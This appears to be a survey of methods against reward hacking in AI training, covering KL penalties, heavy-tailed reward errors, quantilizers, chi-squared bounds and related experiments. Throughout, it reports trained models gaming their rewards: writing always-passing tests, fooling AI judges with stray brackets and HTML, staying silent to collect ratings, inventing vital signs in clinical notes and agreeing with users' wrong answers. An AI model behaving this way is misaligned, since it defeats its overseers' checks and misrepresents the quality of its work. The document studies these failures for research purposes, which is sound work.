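In their classic study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a model can pursue a reward model's scores before its answers get worse. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The smaller models supplied the proxy reward, and the gold model's score counted as the true reward.

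They optimised the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a reflects how much early optimisation helps, and b how quickly it starts to do harm. Under the best-of-n curve, the true reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Under the curve for reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Over-optimisation occurs past the peak, where the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues fitted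 the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gave better answers to begin with and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

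With a higher KL penalty coefficient β, training settled closer to the starting model, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without a penalty. The proxy score at that distance was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues compared the penalty's effect to stopping training early. They cautioned that the result might depend heavily on their settings, and that their training algorithm already limited how far each update could move the model.

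Stopping early helps if it happens near the peak of the gold score. But the gold score exists only in an experiment like this one, and even the gold model's scores can fail to match what people want.

Later papers mostly report similar results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a language model graded the answers, and the trained models exploited this grader to a similar degree at every β from 0 to 0.1. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a coding task on which models cheated by writing a test function that always passes. A stronger KL penalty reduced the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit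 of training disappeared too.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

The curves describe particular training runs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail under some reward errors, however close the model stays to its reference. The paper defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the reward model's error, and shows that the outcome depends on how often X takes extreme values.

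A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every t > 0. By Theorem 1, if a reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

The proof raises the share of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average, because a share c/t of the rewards now exceeds t. Two invented reward distributions, with c = 10, illustrate the penalty for this change. In one, which is heavy-tailed, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. In the other, which is not, the chance is e^(−t).

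| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average reward rises by at least 10. With the exponential tail, this requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at any threshold. With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises, because very large rewards are not especially rare and the model needs to find one only occasionally. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. If V is light-tailed and X is heavy-tailed, some policies earn unlimited proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and being no more useful.

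The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find one. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed β both the reward and the KL divergence will usually grow, which allows real improvement. They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence or adjusts β to hold it at a target. In that case, a model that already earns large rewards from occasional exploits loses less reward by letting its ordinary answers get worse than by exploiting less often.

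The penalty is more useful when tails are light, because a small KL divergence then allows only a small gain in average reward. If X and V are also independent and V has no upper limit, the true reward under the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero (Theorem 4). Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true quality but varies only for mediocre answers. Selecting answers with very high scores then favours mediocre answers with large positive errors and does not raise average quality.

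To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed on most tests, although the larger model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score too highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by roughly 0.02. This is reassuring about these two models, though the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

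Light tails alone therefore don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality depend on each other, so that the features that lead a reward model to score an answer too highly also make the answer worse. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but bounding a reward can create new errors. If a trading program's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, larger losses bring no further penalty.

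### When the reference is only an imitation

The reference policy is only a model of how people behave. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty can therefore fail to restrain a capable agent. Unlike with ordinary distance, two policies can both be close to a third in KL divergence while one is infinitely far from the other. Suppose a human operator never presses a certain button, and an imitator with limited evidence gives the press a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite KL divergence from the human, because it sometimes presses the button.

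Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator. It combines every computer program that could have produced the recorded human behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. For each program that describes the human well, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then does whatever gets the most reward. The record fits both equally well, so if the added instructions take, say, 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. Once the event occurs, an agent can adopt the reward-seeking behaviour for a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

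More data on human behaviour hardly helps, because it covers only events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with Mixtral as the student, and it earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral was also the reference policy. A fixed penalty per token (a word or part of a word) was hard to tune, so they gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

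The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring model rated as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Because silent turns were short, the agent could collect many of these ratings. The first few silent turns were improbable and used up most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns.

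GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of them, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can routinely do something the reference policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding to a student with silence, so the agent has probably moved further from real people than its budget suggests. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. They advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence.

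The experiment shows that a real model can change its behaviour lastingly while incurring the penalty only once. However, the resulting failure, silence, is mild, and the theorem describes an imitator that no computer can run. The experiment also leaves open whether the most rewarding behaviours are generally simple, as the theory assumes.

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more pessimistic imitator of the human as the reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible theories about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one plausible theory gives pressing the button zero probability, no finite KL budget permits the press. When the theories disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. With high probability, any policy within the budget relative to this imitator is also within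 it relative to the real human. The researchers summarize the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at a useful scale, and it would hold back an agent whose best ideas no human would have.

### Why some recent recipes drop the penalty

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the training algorithm GRPO with a KL penalty built in, but many later recipes leave it out. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes removing the penalty as common practice and says that this lets the model change more freely and did not lead to over-optimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the model and its reference together would not fit in the memory of two GPUs. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the best strength for the penalty varies by subject, and a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Gradient Regularization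 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) names GLM-4.5 as another model trained without the penalty, and Kimi as one whose developers kept it for stability.

This trend reflects a change in rewards. A program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution is much harder to fool than a reward model, so there is less need to stay close to the reference policy. Staying close can also hurt performance. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 98% to 82%. *FG-ExPO* (2026) proposes a compromise that loosens the penalty on batches of questions that are hard for the model and tightens it on easy ones.

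Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied counselling and creative writing, where there is no answer key. They found that training on a reward model's score alone eventually made results worse on outside tests. In their method, a second language model regularly reads the answers produced in training and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every answer. This allowed longer training and gave better results. The method automates additions to the list of penalties, but it can penalise a habit only after the habit has appeared in training and the second model has recognised it.

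### Penalizing steepness instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep the model where the reward is accurate without tying it to its starting point. If two nearly identical answers receive very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. Their method therefore steers training away from narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to the model would cause a large drop. It maximises

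E[R] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where R is the proxy reward, J is its expected value, and ∇J measures how steeply J changes as the model's parameters change. The penalty weight is γ. Training estimates the penalty by calculating the gradient twice, the second time after a small step. In one set of runs this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

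The table gives results for small Qwen models. The first two rows show how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, and the others show accuracy on school mathematics.

| Task, reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
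| Mathematics, fixed rules, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When fixed rules set the reward, the KL penalty made the 0.5-billion-parameter model worse, which fits many developers' decision to drop it. When an AI judge set the reward, leaving the penalty out was disastrous for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 0.5-billion-parameter model, also trained with an AI judge, had learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. On the instruction tasks, the KL penalty helped even though the researchers stopped runs early, so its benefit there seems greater than Gao and colleagues' comparison with early stopping would suggest.

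The gradient penalty also helped on harder mathematics with a rule-based reward. Without it, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after the first 250 steps, while accuracy on the easiest questions kept rising. With it, accuracy on the hardest questions reached 16.2%.

A steepness penalty can miss a wrong peak in the reward if the peak is broad. For example, if a reward model overrates flattery in any wording, small changes to a flattering language model barely affect its score. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour such a peak, though they did not observe this. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among separate tokens.

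They also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. In theory, i fully optimised stages with the same β give the same result as one stage with β/i. In the business plan example with β = 1, the probability of flattery would be 17% after the first stage, 80% after the second and 99% after the third. In practice, resets beat every fixed β the researchers tried on a summarisation task. They attribute this to long stages settling on broader peaks. But each reset removes the penalty for all departure so far, so the model is no longer held to its original human-like behaviour.

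### Penalizing only the suspicious samples

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the KL penalty selectively when training image generators. One of their proxy rewards measures whether software can read the requested words in a picture. A model trained on this reward alone produces noisy images with legible words and blurred backgrounds. They argue that the penalty is needed only where the proxy ranks a worse image above a better one, and that the penalty slows learning elsewhere.

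The true ranking is unknown, so GARDO compares the proxy's ranking of each batch of images with the rankings from two other reward models. If the proxy ranks an image far higher than the other two do, its score is suspect, and roughly the most suspect 10% of images incur the penalty. GARDO also resets the reference policy and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest. The table shows results after 600 training steps. HPSv3 is a separate model of human preferences that was not used in training.

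| Training | Readable text | HPSv3 score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO learned the task as well as the unpenalized model while keeping the original quality. On a second task, which rewarded images for containing the right objects in the right arrangement, it again matched the unpenalized model's score of 0.95. Its HPSv3 score was 9.27, above the unpenalized model's 6.73 but below the original 9.70, so it lost some quality. The ordinary KL penalty kept quality higher, at 10.17, but reached only 0.81 on the task.

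The gate works only if the other reward models detect the flaw. If all three overrate the flawed image, their scores agree and it incurs no penalty. He et al. say their method's main limitation is its dependence on these extra models, chiefly because of the cost of extending it to video.

### Why human-like text is only a partial stand-in for safety

Staying close to human text protects some things that nobody listed. People's writing reflects many norms, such as not insulting strangers, and a model that keeps its reference probabilities keeps most of those habits. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's case of frozen attributes, but a KL penalty helps preserve only a way of writing.

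Some harmful behaviour is common in human writing. If the reference policy flatters 30% of the time instead of 1%, the same advantage of 3 units raises flattery to 90% at β = 1. *Wrong the Same Way* similarly points out that, among answers a flawed checker accepts, the penalty preserves the reference policy's mixture of good and bad ones, which helps only if that mixture is better than what training would otherwise reach.

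The consequences of a response are also hard to predict from its words alone. "Take two tablets" is ordinary advice, but it can harm a patient who is allergic to them. A reference policy that has not learned to ask about allergies gives the same advice to patients with and without the allergy, and a model that copies it incurs no penalty.

KL divergence measures how unusual a change is, averaged over the model's answers, regardless of how much harm it does. Suppose a model used British spelling in 10% of its answers and now always does. That harmless change produces a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. If the model instead goes from giving lethal instructions in one answer in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence is about 0.006 nats, nearly 400 times smaller. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of only 0.7 units would produce that increase. Chi-squared penalties and quantilizers limit such increases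 in rare behaviour more tightly.

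## Limits on departure that also bound unlisted costs

Some limits restrict how much more likely the agent can make any action than it is under the reference policy. They penalize an increase in a rare harm far more strongly than a KL penalty does. A harm that is rare in human behaviour then stays fairly rare in the agent's, whether or not anyone listed it. This is the strongest reply to the complaint that a list of penalties is never complete, and a short proof supports it.

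### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected reward. A quantilizer, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected reward and picks one at random from the top share q. The reference distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. With q = 0.01, the agent picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of what people do. With q = 1, it imitates people.

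Let π₀(a) be the probability of action a under the reference policy and π(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Let c(a) be the harm the action does, which can be anything that is never negative. Actions outside the top share have π(a) = 0. For those inside it, the quantilizer scales up the reference probabilities so that they add up to 1, which makes π(a) = π₀(a)/q. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as before, and

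E_π[c] = Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · E_π₀[c]

A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of a reference policy's actions, ranked by expected reward. Its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. The bound holds for every nonnegative cost at once, so nobody has to know what the cost measures.

Suppose a firm rewards a stock-trading agent only for profit. One in 100,000 of the plans that human traders choose causes a crash, and a crash does 100 units of damage, so the expected damage from a trader's plan is 0.001 units. If crashing the market is the most profitable plan, a maximiser does it every time, causing 100 units of damage. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a crash with at most one plan in 1,000, so its expected damage is at most 0.1. The expected damage reaches 0.1 only if every plan that causes a crash is among the most profitable 1%. If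 crashes were unrelated to profit, it would stay at 0.001.

The proof depends on the random choice, because an agent that always took the single best plan from the top 1% would give that plan probability 1, however rarely people choose it. A quantilizer gets as much reward as possible within the cap. It raises the highest-scoring actions to 1/q times their reference probability, the most the cap allows, until it has no probability left to assign.

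*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. The bound also covers the helpers that could get round attainable utility preservation, because building a helper is itself an action. If people almost never hand their work to a ruthless maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

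The proof requires that costs are never negative, so it does not guarantee that unlisted benefits are preserved. If human traders sometimes report fraud they notice, but doing so earns no profit, a quantilizer may never report it.

### The chi-squared bound

Chi-squared divergence turns the same idea into a single number that training can penalize. Its definition is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a)

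The chi-squared divergence of the agent's policy π from the reference policy π₀ equals the average of the ratio π(a)/π₀(a) over the agent's own actions, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it grows far more slowly when the agent takes up an action that was very rare under π₀.

The bound on costs starts from the difference between the two expected costs:

E_π[c] − E_π₀[c] = Σ (π(a) − π₀(a)) · c(a)

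Dividing the first factor by √π₀(a) and multiplying the second by it leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ [(π(a) − π₀(a)) / √π₀(a)] · [√π₀(a) · c(a)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the other. The squares of the first factor add up to χ², and those of the second add up to the reference policy's average squared cost. Hence

E_π[c] ≤ E_π₀[c] + √(χ² · E_π₀[c²])

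Subtracting a constant from c does not change the difference in expected costs. The variance of c can therefore replace the average square, which makes the bound slightly tighter. As with the quantilizer, c can be any harm, but here its average square must be small. A harm that is usually mild and very occasionally enormous can have a low average and a huge average square.

The first two rows of this table repeat examples given earlier for the KL penalty.

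| Change from the reference policy | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling, from 10% of answers to all | 2.3 | 9 | 10 |
| Lethal instructions, from one in a million to one in a thousand | 0.006 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Any event, from one in a billion to 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 10 million |

In the last row, the KL divergence is 0.01 × ln(10⁷) + 0.99 × ln(0.99), or about 0.15. The chi-squared divergence is 0.01² divided by 10⁻⁹, or 100,000. A KL penalty is therefore much smaller for this change than for the switch in spelling, while a chi-squared penalty is vastly larger. But the chi-squared divergence is still lower for the lethal instructions than for the spelling. Only the largest ratio, which a quantilizer limits, ranks all three changes by rarity.

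The stock market example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a largest ratio of 100, a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the human traders. Suppose a developer sets the limit at one of these figures, and an agent then causes as many crashes as that limit allows.

| Limit | Highest chance of a crash | Highest expected cost |
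|---|---|---|
| No ratio above 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 46% | 46 |

All three limits allow the same quantilizer, but their worst cases differ by a factor of more than 400. The stricter measures also deal with the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. In the earlier example with a threshold of a million, the change that had a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of 100 million.

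### Rewards that stop tracking what people want

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same inequality to bound the true reward as a whole. This first required a definition of reward hacking. An earlier definition counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which almost no real proxy is. The new definition starts from how designers choose proxies. In a traffic simulator, a designer might reward average speed because, when people drive as they usually do, commutes are shorter at higher speeds.

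A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, the trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation between speed and commuting time did not reflect it.

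To get their bound, Laidlaw and colleagues rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled true reward then has variance 1 − r². Putting this difference in place of c in the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives

G_true ≥ (1/r) · (G_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

G_true and G_proxy are the gains in true and proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. If r = 0.8, a policy that gains 1 on the proxy at a chi-squared divergence of 1.25 gains at least 0.41 in true reward. At a divergence of 4, with the same proxy gain, the true reward may fall, but by no more than 0.25. The designer can train an agent to maximise the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². As long as the expression in brackets stays above zero, the agent cannot be reward hacking.

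Here χ² compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, whereas the usual KL penalty compares their choices within each state. The difference matters when small changes add up. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy reward emphasised the cost of insulin. A trained policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step. Its individual choices looked similar, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad family based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two comparisons coincide for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

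The researchers could not calculate how often a policy visits each state, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output to estimate the ratios. They ran tests in five environments: traffic, glucose, a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, a language model trained on a small reward model and judged by a larger one, and a gridworld. In the gridworld, a robot earns proxy reward for watering tomatoes and also for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered.

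The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
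| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The agent always did better than the reference policy with the chi-squared penalty and always did worse without a penalty. In the glucose simulator, the chi-squared penalty recovered most of the possible improvement. Most of the benefit came from comparing states. A KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9 for glucose, close to the chi-squared result, while a chi-squared penalty on actions alone reached −74.8. The choice of divergence made a large difference only in the tomato world. For the language model, the gap between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs.

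Choosing the best penalty weight also required the true reward, which a designer does not have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid this by training the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They pick r by the same worst-case measure. Their tighter bound raises the guaranteed gain from 0.41 to 0.50 in the example with r = 0.8 and a divergence of 1.25. Their agents' worst-case results were better than the original method's in all five environments.

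The theorem applies only if the agent never does anything the reference policy never does, because doing so would make the ratio infinite. Liu and colleagues also found that agents trained with the original method sometimes did such things anyway, because the network that estimates the ratio had been trained too little to detect them. Training the network for longer greatly reduced the problem. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the network detected no states that the reference policy never visits, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed some. The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of the ratio, and the estimate is least reliable for the rare events that matter most.

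The theorem also does not guarantee that any improvement is available. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a world in which some permitted policy is better on both rewards, yet no permitted policy raises the lower bound above zero. In such a world, a cautious designer would stay with the reference policy.

### Choosing the cap from data

*Embedded Agency* asks how anyone is to estimate the reference policy's expected error or settle on an acceptable level of risk. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, offer a partial answer. Their agent mixes a safe reference policy π₀ with an optimised policy π_new by giving each action a probability proportional to

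min(π_new(a), k · π₀(a))

where k is the cap. A low k keeps the agent near the reference policy, and a high one lets it follow the optimised policy. The user names the highest average loss they will accept. The method reweights past data from the safe policy to estimate the loss at each value of k, starting with the safest, and stops before the estimate, with a margin for error, exceeds the user's limit. The user therefore never has to guess a value for k or q.

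In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on protein design, and the loss was the share of proposals that broke the problem's rules. Without a cap, this share soon rose above 80%. The cap held it near the chosen limit. Moderate limits (above 60%) produced slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The guarantee holds on average over many cases, with a small excess that depends on how stable the procedure is, provided the kinds of situation the agent meets do not change. It also covers only the measured loss. The cap limits every ratio, so it bounds unmeasured harms too, but the method picks the cap without considering them. If the measured loss is still acceptable at k = 10,000, the method may allow an unlisted harm to become 10,000 times as common or more.

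### Envelope sampling

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) deals with a related problem. A developer has a cheap AI judge and can afford to have experts label only a few outputs to correct the judge before training. Developers usually choose typical outputs of the current model for labeling. If the judge overrates only a few rare outputs, this sample will probably miss them, and training will then make them common.

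Envelope sampling picks outputs that training might make common. It considers every reward within a set distance of the judge's and asks how likely each output could become if the model trained on that reward. The highest such probability determines how often the output appears in the sample for experts to label. The theorem behind the method bounds the regret, which is how far the trained model falls short of the one that training on the true reward would produce:

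regret ≤ C · V / (2β)

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty and V is the variance of the judge's remaining errors over the sampled outputs. C is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a model that training might produce to its probability in the sample. Envelope sampling minimizes the worst-case value of C.

This guarantee also depends on a ratio, but it is much narrower than a quantilizer's. It assumes that both the true reward and the corrected judge lie within the set distance of the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that people usually cannot verify this. The method helps people find costs that the judge missed. However, the experts' labels define the "true reward", so the method does not bound harms that the experts overlook, unlike a quantilizer, which limits even costs that nobody has found.

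It did this well in two experiments. In the first, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs even when the model had made them up. A stronger model, standing in for physicians, labelled eight notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. When the eight were typical notes, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%, and the quality score fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the eight came from the envelope, training lowered the share to 1.0% and raised the quality score only slightly, to 0.658.

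In the second, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Training on this judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and so did not reveal the flaw. Correcting it with 256 labels from the envelope instead lowered the error rate to 2.1%.

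### The price of the guarantee

Shrinking q weakens a quantilizer's bound proportionally, while the benefit grows slowly. If the scores of human plans follow a bell curve, going from the top 1% to the top millionth raises the average score from about 2.7 to about 5 standard deviations above the mean, but makes the bound 10,000 times weaker. At the top millionth, the stock market agent's guarantee would be an expected cost of at most 1,000, which is useless because even a crash that is sure to happen costs only 100. Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since no answer can become more than n times as likely as before. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, n went up to 60,000, so the cap ruled out very little.

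The bound can also compound over a series of actions. Suppose a human trader is equally likely to buy or sell at each step, and buying 20 times in a row would corner the market. The human would do this in about one in a million sequences of 20 trades. An agent that quantilizes each step separately, with q = 0.5 and a reward that always favours buying, does it every time. Quantilizing at most doubles the probability of each action, but 20 doublings multiply the probability of the whole sequence by about a million. If each purchase did separate harm, the total would at most double, so the danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of steps.

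Quantilizing whole plans avoids the compounding, but the agent then gets only one selection for the entire plan. The forum post *quantilal control for finite mdps* instead treats the unknown cost as a hidden penalty in the reward at each step and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy under that assumption. Harms that build up unnoticed over many steps fit the assumption only if the state description records the build-up.

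Like a KL penalty, a cap does little about harm that is already common under the reference policy, such as flattery. Even a rare harm can matter at scale. If a model holds a million conversations a day and its reference policy gives a lethal answer in one of every million, a cap of 100 would allow 100 lethal answers a day. The reference may also be a poor imitation of people. Cohen and colleagues' imitator, for example, presses the forbidden button once in 1,000 times, so a quantilizer that used it as the reference with q = 0.01 could press the button 10% of the time.

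The cap limits unfamiliar successes as well as unfamiliar harms. If chemists would propose a certain excellent drug once in ten billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 proposes it at most once in 100 million. The quantilizer can still be very useful, since it can work at the level of the best 1% of human attempts, quickly and without tiring. This suits jobs that people already do well and seldom do disastrously. For a problem that no person has come close to solving, the developer has to loosen the cap until it guarantees almost nothing. Replacing the reference policy with a more capable one doesn't avoid this tradeoff. If the developer uses the first quantilizer as the new reference and quantilizes again at 0.01, the new agent may be up to 100 times as likely as the first quantilizer to take any given action, and up to 10,000 times as likely as a person.

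## Charging for energy, effort and length

Penalizing resource use only requires measuring the resource, whereas a quantilizer needs a model of human behaviour as its reference. Designers of walking robots routinely lower the reward when the robot uses more effort, and developers of language models lower it for long answers, mostly to protect motors or save computation. Some writers on AI safety have suggested using resource penalties to stop a capable agent from taking over more of the world than its job requires. Training experiments support using the penalties to save resources, but the case for using them to restrain a capable agent rests on thought experiments.

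### Effort in walking robots

A typical reward for a walking robot pays for speed and subtracts a weighted measure of effort, such as the sum of the squared torques (turning forces) at its joints. In a simple version, a robot moving at speed v earns

v − c · (1 + v²)

and a robot standing still earns 0. Here c is the penalty weight, the 1 is the fixed effort of being in motion, and v² is the extra effort of going faster. If the robot moves at all, its best speed is 1/(2c), where a little more speed would add as much to the charge as to the reward. Its score at that speed is 1/(4c) − c.

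| Weight c | Best speed if moving | Score at that speed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.4 | Moves at speed 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | Moves at speed 2 |
| 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.11 | Moves at speed 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | −0.18 | Stands still |

As c rises to 0.5, the robot slows to a speed of 1. When c is above 0.5, the robot stops, so no value of c makes it walk at half that speed. The SafeLife agents also stopped moving when their impact penalty was too large.

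Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, used an energy charge to train a four-legged robot. Apart from two terms for drifting sideways and turning, their reward at each step was

−20 · |v − v_target| − 0.04 · power + 20 · v_target

The first term penalizes the robot for missing its target speed. Power is the torque times the joint speed, added up over 12 motors. The last term is a bonus for staying upright. For a robot that stands still, the first and last terms cancel and the power is zero, so its reward is 0, as in the simple example. The robot first learned to stand still, after about 500 of its 15,000 rounds of training, and then began to move.

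Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three speeds without specifying how the robot should move its legs. The robot learned to walk at the lowest speed, trot at the middle one and bounce at the highest. In simulation, they compared its energy use with that of a conventional controller, which follows a fixed pattern of footfalls and does not directly minimise energy.

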